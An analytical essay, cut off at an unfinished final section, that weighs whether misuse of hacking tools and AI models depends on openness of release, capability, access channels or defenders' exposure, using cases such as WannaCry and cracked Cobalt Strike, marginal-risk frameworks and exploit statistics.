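# Is misuse driven by openness, by capability or by access channels? Evidence from hacking tools and AI models

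## The question and the rival explanations

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, is available only through its provider's service, and the provider can monitor users, refuse requests and cut people off. Developers, governments and researchers have argued for several years over whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models, and much of the argument concerns misuse. People who favour restrictions often assume that a tool anyone can download will do more damage than one its maker controls.

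Computer security has a longer record to check that assumption against. Governments, companies, researchers and criminals have built hacking tools for decades. They have kept some secret, sold others and posted others online for free, and tools of all three kinds have caused serious harm. Public availability may drive the harm, or it may matter less than how powerful a tool is, how attackers got it, or how many targets had left themselves undefended.

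### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, covers faulty procedures as well as faulty code. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control, and a patch is the software maker's fix.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 involved all of these factors. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It spread through a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows, using EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, the company had released a patch on 14 March, two months earlier, but many computers around the world still lacked it.

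A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for Google's yearly count, which was 90 in 2025. One of the 90 was a flaw in Oracle's business software that extortionists were exploiting by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. WannaCry was not a zero-day attack in this sense because the patch already existed. NIST's *zero day attack* glossary entry is narrower and requires that the flaw was previously unknown, so the two definitions differ when a software maker knows about a flaw but has not yet fixed it. Google's is more useful here because it depends on whether defenders could have protected themselves.

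### Between open and closed

Few tools are simply open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access to AI systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert assessment, lists seven. They range from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, code and training data anyone can copy. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares the closed end to the trading algorithms that hedge funds keep for themselves. Most public models are more accurately called "open-weight" than "open-source", because their developers publish the weights but not the training data. Hacking tools vary along a similar scale.

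| Position | Who can get the tool | Hacking example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The maker | Exploits the NSA kept for its own use | Google's Flamingo |
| Licensed | Customers or approved users | Cobalt Strike, sold to security testers | Meta's first LLaMA, meant for approved researchers |
| Hosted | Account holders, on the provider's terms | Attack services that criminals rent | Claude 4 |
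| Cracked or leaked copy | Whoever finds or buys a copy | Cobalt Strike with its licence controls disabled | LLaMA after it leaked |
| Public download | Anyone | Exploit code that a researcher posts online | DeepSeek R1 |

Release mode and access channel are different because users can get a tool in ways its maker did not choose, such as through a cracked copy. A tool's release mode is whether its maker keeps it secret, sells it, hosts it or lets anyone copy it. The access channel is how a particular user gets it, which may be through a licence, a hosted account, resale, theft, a leak or a public download.

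A tool's intended users and its actual users often differ. Security professionals use Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, to simulate attacks on their clients. Microsoft reports that criminals used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years, and that a cracked copy helped the attackers who hit Ireland's health service in 2021. Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits, turned up first with a surveillance company's customer, then with suspected Russian spies and then with criminals in China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) leaves open how it passed between them. Meta approved applicants for LLaMA case by case in February 2023, but the weights were circulating online about a week later.

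A public tool can also be hard to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting computers lowers the price, and some smaller open-weight models run on a personal computer, but being able to download a model doesn't guarantee being able to run it.

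Tools can also move along the scale, though mostly in one direction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the staged release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered broader access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights, but it cannot undo that step.

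### Four explanations of harm

The most familiar explanation is release mode. Brammer (2023) argues in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* that the risk of malicious use rises as access to a model widens. A developer who publishes weights can no longer see who uses them or withdraw permission, and users can strip out the safeguards. But Brammer bases this conclusion on interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group, not on counts of misuse.

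If release mode were the main cause of misuse, harm should jump when a closed tool becomes public and fall when its maker withdraws a public one. Public tools should also do more harm than closed tools of equal power. The fall after a withdrawal is the hardest of these effects to observe because copies survive. When a hosting site deletes a model, casual users may give up, but determined users find copies elsewhere. A small drop after a withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against release mode as the main cause.

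Capability means what a tool lets people do that they could not do without it. If capability is the main driver of misuse, harm should rise whenever attackers get a much stronger tool, whether its maker sold it or gave it away, and publishing a weak tool should change little. Misuse of AI models should grow first with the strongest closed models and then, after a delay, with open-weight models that match them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that delay at under a year.

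Capability and release mode are harder to separate for AI than this suggests. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability of an open-weight model is whatever a well-resourced team can get from it after removing its safeguards and training it further, whereas a closed model can be judged as its provider runs it. Two models with the same underlying ability may therefore differ in what a criminal can do with them, purely because their makers released them differently.

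If the access channel matters most, harm should track who obtains the tool and how, whether by buying, stealing or reselling it, even if it never becomes public. Blocking a route should reduce harm while the tool's capability and official release mode stay the same. The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike is a test of this. Fortra, which sells the product, reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% over two years in which it worked with Microsoft and others to take down the servers behind them. This large drop points towards the access channel, but it measures copies rather than victims, and the figure comes from the company whose product was being abused.

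Exposure is the number of targets still undefended against a tool when someone uses it. If exposure mattered most, the same exploit should do great damage one month and be nearly useless later, as patches spread, even if the code stays online. WannaCry is the best-known evidence. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament, found that every infected organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even organisations that hadn't patched.

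That finding is limited because every target in a single attack faces the same tool, released in the same way and held by the same attackers, so only the defences differ between targets. Exposure will therefore nearly always look like the deciding factor when victims of one attack are compared with non-victims. Testing whether exposure also explains why some tools do more harm than others requires comparisons across tools and over time.

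The four explanations are not exclusive. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, points out that a vulnerability causes harm only when an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to the target. Tse and colleagues similarly combine four factors of their own (deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience), so the same model can be tolerable in a well-defended society and intolerable in a poorly defended one. If harm behaves like a product, in which any factor near zero brings the total near zero, then the "main cause" has to mean the factor whose variation accounts for most of the variation in harm. WannaCry alone is not enough to identify that factor, because its exploit was powerful, stolen and public at the same time as a great many machines lacked the patch. We learn more from cases where one factor changed while the others stayed roughly constant,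 such as the release of a patch for an exploit that was already public, or the resale of a tool that never became public.

### What counts as harm

"More harm" can mean more victims, worse damage to each victim, more money lost, or longer-lasting damage. Which of two tools did more harm can depend on the measure used.

By number of victims, WannaCry, which used a leaked state exploit, did far more harm than the licensed spyware Predator. Fortune (2017) reported that WannaCry had locked more than 200,000 computers. Predator, which the surveillance company Intellexa sells, was aimed at "several hundred accounts", according to a Google warning that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reproduces. Predator may well do more harm per victim, since a government that can read a dissident's phone may be able to imprison the dissident, while most owners of a locked computer lose files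 and time.

Financial figures are a poor guide to WannaCry's effect on the NHS. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, so a tally of payments would put the harm at zero, and the health department did not know what the disruption had cost when the National Audit Office investigated in 2017. The audit office's report records 6,912 appointments that NHS England knew had been cancelled and gives an estimated total of more than 19,000.

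Ranking the cases by persistence gives yet another order. Only two hospitals were still diverting emergency patients four days after WannaCry struck, whereas Fortra was still trying to shut down cracked copies of Cobalt Strike years after criminals began using them.

Some published figures do not measure harm. The year 2025 was the first in which Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware mainly to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups. This does not show that closed, licensed tools are the leading problem, because a vulnerability used against five people counts the same as one used against five thousand. The Cobalt Strike figure of 1.5 million devices counts attempted infections, and the Predator figure of several hundred accounts counts targets. Neither can be compared with WannaCry's 200,000 locked computers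 without adjustment.

### Problems of inference

Much misuse goes undetected, and some kinds are harder to detect than others. Charrier and colleagues say that their count covers only zero-days that were detected and disclosed. They think it is too low for devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which mostly lack the security software that would reveal an intrusion. They also suspect that surveillance vendors have become better at hiding. For AI models, recorded cases will tend to overstate the closed models' share of misuse. The provider of a closed model can search its own logs for abuse and publish what it finds, but the developer of an open model has no such logs when people run it on their own computers.

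A lack of reported misuse of open-weight models is evidence of safety to the extent that people would have noticed the misuse. They would probably notice a catastrophe but could easily miss many small frauds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore goes slightly too far in warning that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety.

Selection bias is a separate problem. Investigators write up tools because something went badly wrong, so nearly all the well-documented cases are bad ones. WannaCry is famous, but an agency exploit that leaked and caused no harm has no official inquiry, and one that never leaked has no public history. The same is true of AI. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, and only a handful appear in any account of misuse. Case histories can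 show how a leak or a release leads to harm, but estimating how often it does also requires data on the tools that nobody misused.

The hardest problem is knowing what attackers would have used instead. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives an example. In 2023 researchers from MIT tested what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making pandemic pathogens, found the results alarming and recommended against letting weights spread. They had not checked how much of the same information was available through an ordinary web search, so their test could not show the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. When OpenAI and the research institute RAND each made that comparison, neither found that people with language models did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Stronger models than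 those of the time could change that result.

The 80% fall in cracked copies of Cobalt Strike is also hard to interpret because attackers could switch to other tools. If the criminals who lost it moved to a free tool that worked as well (substitution), the takedowns spared few victims. If the replacements were worse or took months to learn, the takedowns prevented some attacks. Fortra's count of copies is consistent with either explanation.

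## Theories of when publishing a tool increases misuse

Publishing a tool gives it to attackers and defenders at once. Lawyers, computer scientists and AI researchers have built several models of which side gains more, and most of these models began as arguments about software flaws.

### Disclosure in computer security

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) compared two conflicting slogans. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that systems get safer when outsiders can inspect them, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. Swire proposed judging a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, an approach summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

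| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: facts that everyone already has | Open source: code that outsiders check for flaws |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: warnings that defenders pass to one another |

Swire thought that secrecy often protects computers less well than minefields. A hidden defence works best the first time an attacker meets it, but hackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times. They learn from each failure, so secrecy soon stops helping.

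The open-source view also assumes that disclosure gives attackers little that they lacked, that it improves the design of defences, and that the improvements reach the people who need them. Swire argued that in practice at least one of these assumptions is often false. In the WannaCry case, the improvements did not reach everyone who needed them.

Adam Shostack praised Swire's paper in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) but called its model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks effects as high or low without giving numbers. The model therefore gives no clear answer when a disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders, as a working exploit usually does.

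Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that computer security differs in kind from physical security, because people notice a stolen chair but may never learn that someone hacked them. Defenders can learn only from attacks they detect, so secret spyware may keep working for years, and publishing the flaw it exploits may be the quickest way to make it useless.

### From software flaws to AI research

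*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether this reasoning applies to AI. A dispute over the text generator GPT-2 prompted the paper. OpenAI held back the largest versions in 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, such as that attackers would build their own version anyway. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that this was possible.

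Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of publication on attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they must understand the work, and the work must contain most of what an attack needs. Publication therefore most helps attackers skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An original idea mainly helps very capable attackers, working code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

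Defenders gain more from publication when they would not otherwise have known about the problem and when publication leads more people to work on it. They also need a fix that works and can reach everyone at risk cheaply. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it.

Disclosing flaws works badly for locks, because they are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the lock case. Shortly before they wrote, criminals had used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no company can patch.

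Software that detects AI output is only a partial answer. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used their own detector to filter its articles, the ones that got past were harder to detect afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Detecting fake voices might also require someone to monitor private calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They compared fields without counting incidents, and they left aside benefits other than security. This difference also depends on what attackers do with the AI. If attackers use a model to find software flaws, programmers can still patch those flaws, so much of the argument for openness still holds, but the argument is much weaker if attackers use a model to fake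 voices.

### The marginal-risk framework

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors proposed a procedure for estimating marginal risk in the Stanford HAI paper on open models. An analyst should:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse a model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
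4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Showing that an open model can write a convincing scam email is only the first step. The second and third steps change the assessment considerably, because scammers already send such emails in large numbers, and spam filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote the text.

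"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk-assessment procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to voice-cloning scams, and found six of them incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk, which is the fourth step. A study without that evidence may still be right that a danger exists, but it can't show that open models made the danger worse.

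In two trial assessments, they rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models on their own systems. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but users could adapt open models to a particular person, and non-experts could then run the adapted models on a laptop or phone.

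The low rating for hacking dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the strongest tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models are now far more capable, so the rating needs new evidence.

The procedure also doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The result depends on which comparison the analyst chooses, since open models may add a lot of risk compared with web search but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards users can easily get around.

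### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content only on the linked page, which the model has no access to. So a model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails at all.

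They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners, and that open and closed release may then differ little in safety. But they grant closed models one advantage, because a provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. When they wrote, companies had disclosed too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

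They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person pictured agreed.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements are unhelpful. The case that Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew supports this reply. Many developers have their models refuse all nudity, even though this blocks some legitimate uses. That refusal can prevent abuse on a closed service, but people who download the weights can remove it. How a model is released should therefore matter most for misuse that refusals can block without blocking too many legitimate uses. It should matter less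 for phishing, where refusals would have done little.

### From release to use

None of these theories explains who ends up able to use a tool. Solaiman's scale of release partly answers that question with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open releases let outsiders audit a system more thoroughly but give its developer less control over misuse.

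A developer may not be able to limit access to its model as it planned. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Solaiman and colleagues later distinguished making a system available from making it accessible, and divided access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers skills, interfaces and terms of use. Utility covers what a user can get out of the system, including whether it works in their language.

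By their figures, the recommended hardware for privately running DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, cost at least $256,000 in early 2025, while DeepSeek's own service charged $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. A criminal who used the service would have needed an account that DeepSeek could monitor and close, so the model's public release would have made little difference to that criminal's chance of getting caught.

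Ease of use can also matter as much as openness. A simple chat window lets people with few computing skills misuse an open or closed model, while a downloadable model with no interface excludes many of them. Explaining harm by access channel therefore means considering how expensive and difficult each channel is to use, as well as whether it exists.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. A closed tool has 60 customers, a third of them abuse it, and each abuser reaches 50 victims, for a total of 1,000. People download a public tool 100,000 times, and 0.5% of the downloaders are hostile. A tenth of those 500 people succeed in using it, and each of the 50 who succeed reaches 20 victims, also for a total of 1,000.

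Both totals come from the same formula:

harm = number of users × hostile share × success rate × victims per attacker × exposure × severity

The success rate for tool A is 1, assuming that paying customers get enough support to use the tool. Exposure and severity also start at 1 for both tools. In the table, one factor changes at a time, and the unit of harm is one ordinary victim.

| Change | Harm from tool A | Harm from tool B |
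|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each victim of A suffers ten times as much | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A patch protects nine in ten of B's targets, and nobody finds the flaw that A uses | 1,000 | 100 |
| A's maker has 600 customers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| An easier interface lets half of B's hostile users succeed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Only 0.05% of B's downloaders are hostile | 1,000 | 100 |

A tenfold change in any factor changes the total tenfold, but some factors can vary more than others. Even if all 60 customers abused tool A, it would reach only 3,000 victims. It can do far more damage only if its maker finds more customers, each customer attacks more people, or each victim suffers more. Tool B's total depends heavily on the hostile share of its users, which is tiny and which nobody can measure well, because the publisher of a free download has no customer list. An error of a few tenths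 of a percentage point in that share could make tool B look either harmless or worse than tool A.

The factors also affect one another. Publishing a tool increases the number of users but may also reduce exposure by alerting defenders, which is the conflict Swire described. Suppose tool B is published and reaches 1,000 victims in its first month, and patches then halve the number each month. Its total will stay below 2,000. If tool A stays secret and reaches 1,000 victims every month, its total will be 12,000 after a year. But if tool B is a program that imitates voices, no patch arrives, so exposure stays high and B's total keeps growing as A's does. Shevlane and Dafoe were worried about this difference between tools that patches can stop and tools that they can't.

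So far the example counts total harm. Marginal risk is smaller because it counts only the harm a tool adds. Suppose that without tool B, the same 500 hostile users would have turned to an older free tool that 8% of them could use. They would have reached 800 victims, so publishing B added only 200. The same correction applies to closed tools. If 15 of A's 20 abusers could have bought an equally good product from a rival, A added 250 victims.

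### The shifting baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases compound when each release is compared with the last. Tool B added only 200 victims because the older tool already existed, and the next tool's developer will measure against tool B. Suppose each new tool raises harm by 10% over the last. Every release would satisfy a 10% limit, but after ten releases harm would have grown from 1,000 victims to almost 2,600. A 5% limit would not help if developers released twice as often, since twenty increases of 5% would bring the total to about 2,650.

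*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that small increases in risk add up when several developers make them at once. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post also compares AI companies to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, where one laboratory's carelessness does not excuse another's.

A commenter on the post showed that its arithmetic about each developer's share of the risk was too simple, and the post's author accepted the correction. The commenter imagined three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI far more capable than people and only 10% likely to make it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%, but the third developer accounts for less than three percentage points of it. But the correction makes the objection stronger, because it shows that a developer's marginal risk can look small when the total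 risk is already very high.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to relax safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections, provided OpenAI first judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

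Williams and colleagues argue that such a change leaves misuse at the same level only if criminals already know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. They also doubt that switching is always easy, especially from a closed model to an open one.

Shevlane and Dafoe had answered part of the objection in 2020. They argued that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the claims that someone else will publish soon and that their own paper adds little. This rule stops each publisher from using the others as an excuse, but a developer who is the only one to follow it may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing much harm.

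Another answer is to specify the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, distinguishes comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. Developers have been inconsistent about which comparison they use, and the paper recommends that they specify it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the first kind of comparison. It uses historical rates, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk of an attack without language models, then estimates how much risk the models add.

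A fixed baseline, such as the world before AI, shows the accumulated increase in harm and whether the total has become too high, but it can mislead about a single release. If attackers already have an equally capable open model, this comparison will attribute to the new model harm that would happen without it. Explaining past misuse requires a comparison with the tools already available, which shows what a particular release changed. Publishing both figures would make it hard for a developer to hide a large total behind a small increase from one release.

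Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can recall them, so the baseline they set can't fall. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against approving an open release merely because it adds little to the previous one. Tse and colleagues similarly want open-weight developers to set more cautious triggers for safety evaluation before release, since closed providers can still reduce some of the risk afterwards through safeguards and access controls.

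To keep estimates from going out of date, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends recording the assumptions behind each one, such as how often attackers try a method and how well defences stop it. Analysts would revisit these assumptions when a much stronger model or a new kind of attack appeared. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. A budget would stop one developer from adding small increases in risk indefinitely, but it would not limit the total risk from ten developers who each stay within their own budgets.

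## Statistical studies of published exploit code

The example of tools A and B used invented numbers because nobody can count the hostile people among those who download a free tool. Researchers can count something similar for software flaws. Attack code has been published for some flaws but not others, and security companies record which flaws attackers use. Comparing the two groups is the closest thing to a direct test of whether openness increases misuse, although it tests code for single flaws rather than complete tools.

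### Public code compared with exploit kits

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared four lists of software flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database supplied 49,599 known flaws. Exploit-DB, a public archive, held proof-of-concept code for 8,122 flaws. Such code demonstrates an attack but is often not ready for real use. They also collected 114 flaws from more than 90 exploit kits, which package several exploits so that criminals can use them without building their own. Their evidence of real attacks was a list of 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had linked to viruses or network attacks.

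| Where an exploit was available | Flaws | Share used in attacks | Flaws used in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits | 114 | 75.73% | fewer than 90 |
| Exploit-DB but no kit | about 8,000 | 4.08% | about 330 |
| Neither | about 41,400 | 2.10% | about 870 |

Attackers had used three in four of the flaws in exploit kits, one in 25 of those with public code but no place in a kit, and about half that rate of those with neither. But the last column, which is the product of the other two, shows that kits held fewer than 90 of the 1,277 attacked flaws. About two thirds of the attacked flaws were in neither the kits nor the public code that the researchers checked. Attackers must have written exploits for those flaws, bought them or found them somewhere the researchers did not look.

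About 71% of the flaws in Exploit-DB, the public archive, were easy to exploit, against 57% of the flaws that attackers used. Three quarters of the flaws in the kits criminals sold gave an attacker complete access to a system's data, but fewer than one in five of the Exploit-DB flaws did. Allodi and Massacci suggest that security researchers post much of the Exploit-DB code to show off their skills, and that they write proofs of concept to earn rewards from software makers.

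Raw shares can mislead because the lists differ in so many ways. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) addresses this by adapting the case-control design that doctors used in the 1950s to study whether smoking caused lung cancer. Because the doctors could not order people to smoke, they compared the past habits of patients with the disease and similar patients without it. In Allodi and Massacci's study, the attacked flaws were the cases. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the other lists, choosing flaws that could do similar kinds of damage.

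They tested the CVSS score, a standard rating of how severe a flaw is, as the risk factor. Among kit flaws, attackers had used 82% of those with medium or high scores and 20% of those with low scores, a gap of 62 percentage points. The gap was about 11 points among flaws with public code and under 4 points among flaws in general. A company that fixed flaws by severity alone would therefore have spent most of its effort on flaws that attackers ignored.

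The study tested the severity score, but the counts in the 2013 appendix also allow a comparison of flaws with and without public code. Among flaws in software that appears in Symantec's attack records, attackers had used about 33% of those with public code alone and about 9% of those with neither. The headline figure of 4% is low partly because Exploit-DB covers many obscure programs, and Symantec was unlikely to record attacks on them.

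A stricter match, in which the samples had the same mix of programs as the attacked flaws, gave about 55% and 36%. Allodi and Massacci warn that this match added a lot of statistical noise. Even so, the ratio fell from almost four to one and a half, which suggests that part of the apparent effect of public code comes from the software it targets.

### What criminals pay for

In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied sellers on a Russian criminal forum, which the paper calls RuMarket. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to join the forum, then examined its trade from July 2010 to April 2017. Members offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws, in 38 packages priced from $100 to $8,000. The packages were single exploits, malware with an exploit built in, or kits for rent.

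Of the 78 exploits that had been on the market long enough to judge, 66 (85%) targeted flaws that Symantec had seen in attacks. Based on Allodi's coefficients, which allow for severity, an advert with twice as many replies had about twice the odds of attack, and a package at twice the price had about half the odds.

These are correlations in a small sample, and Allodi does not claim they establish a cause. But they fit the access-channel explanation, because criminals used most of the exploits on this market and were more likely to use the cheap and popular ones. A low price gives more people access to a tool for sale, much as publication does for a free one.

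Publishing an exploit also competes with selling it, since the forum's buyers were paying for something that free code did not give them. The administrators blocked a member asking $3,000 for an exploit of a known Windows flaw because they considered the exploit already public or about to be.

Few of these exploits were secret the way the NSA's were. The median exploit went on sale about three months after the flaw became public, and the median for exploits that first appeared in kits was almost ten months. Buyers depended on victims who had not yet installed a patch, so exposure mattered as well.

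### Public code and the volume of attacks

A larger data set points to a stronger link between public code and attacks. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, covers 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. It commissioned Cyentia, a research firm, to analyse data from nearly 500 organisations that used the product. Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other security devices, contributed records of attacks.

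Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, 3.7% showed signs of attack, and 1.3% had both. Division gives the chance that attackers used a flaw with public code:

1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20%

For flaws without public code, the chance was:

(3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) = 2.4 ÷ 93.5 ≈ 2.6%

Attackers therefore used flaws with public code about eight times as often as flaws without it. Because the published percentages are rounded, the ratio could be between about 7 and 8.5. The same calculation can be done for the older flaws in Volume 7 and for the totals in the 2013 study.

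| Data | Attacked, with public code | Attacked, without public code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, 2013 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |
| Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, flaws from 1999 to 2017 | 5.4% | 0.8% | about 7 |
| Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, flaws from 2017 to 2020 | 20% | 2.6% | about 8 |

Between Kenna's two periods, the shares changed a great deal but the ratio hardly moved. The analysts attribute the change in the shares to the official list of flaws growing much faster than the supply of exploit code after 2017, and to their own addition of new sources of attack data. Estimates of the chance that attackers will use a given flaw therefore depend heavily on who is counting, while the ratio is steadier, at least when the same people count.

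Even with a ratio of eight, sensors detected no attacks on 80% of the flaws with public code. About 65% of the attacked flaws had no public code, close to the 69% in the 2013 data.

Public code makes more difference to the volume of attacks. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much activity as the others, across six times as many organisations. Flaws with public code were only a third of the attacked flaws but accounted for roughly nine tenths of the recorded activity, whether the factor of 15 compares totals or averages per flaw. Some flaws are easy to exploit without any code, which could distort the comparison, so the analysts repeated it for flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, and the factor rose to nearly 30.

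Most exploited flaws are detected in attacks on only a small share of organisations. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* follows 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers used. For three quarters of them, fewer than one in 11,000 organisations detected attacks in the six months after the flaw was published. Only 6% reached one organisation in a hundred. Volume 6 also reports that exploit code was already public for more than half of these flaws when they were published, which is hard to reconcile with the one third in Volume 7. The samples differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat either share as exact.

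### Code released before the patch

Volume 7 also examines whether exploit code that appears before the patch helps or harms defenders. Volume 6 had found that attacks came earlier in such cases, and the analysts tested three hypotheses about why.

In Kenna's data, customers took slightly longer to fix a flaw when its exploit code came out before the patch, an average of 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first. This doesn't support the argument some researchers make for early release, that it makes organisations fix flaws sooner.

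Early release of exploit code might instead help security companies detect attacks that were already happening. If so, detections should jump as soon as a company issues a detection rule. For 17% of the flaws, somebody detected an attack on the first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity. The rules also tended to come out sooner when the patch came out before the exploit code.

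The analysts could not reject the remaining hypothesis, that early code helps attackers. Attacks came 98 days earlier on average when exploit code preceded the patch. They concluded that releasing exploits before patches, and perhaps releasing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

The figure of 98 days is weaker evidence than it looks because it is counted from the release of the patch. Suppose attacks on every flaw begin 60 days after the flaw becomes public, whether or not anyone publishes exploit code. Attacks then begin 60 days after a patch released on the first day, but only 10 days after a patch that takes 50 days. The second flaw seems to be attacked 50 days earlier, although exploit code had no effect. Flaws whose code precedes the patch will often have slow patches, so some of the 98 days probably reflects software makers' delays. The average also grows with the length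 of the record, and it was only 47 days in Volume 6.

The time organisations took to fix flaws varied much more between software makers than the pace of attacks did. Organisations fixed half of their flaws in Microsoft and Google products in about 22 days, but needed around 900 days for Linux and SAP products. An exploit published for a slow-to-fix product therefore stays useful to attackers for years, much longer than one for a quickly updated product.

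### How the two findings fit together

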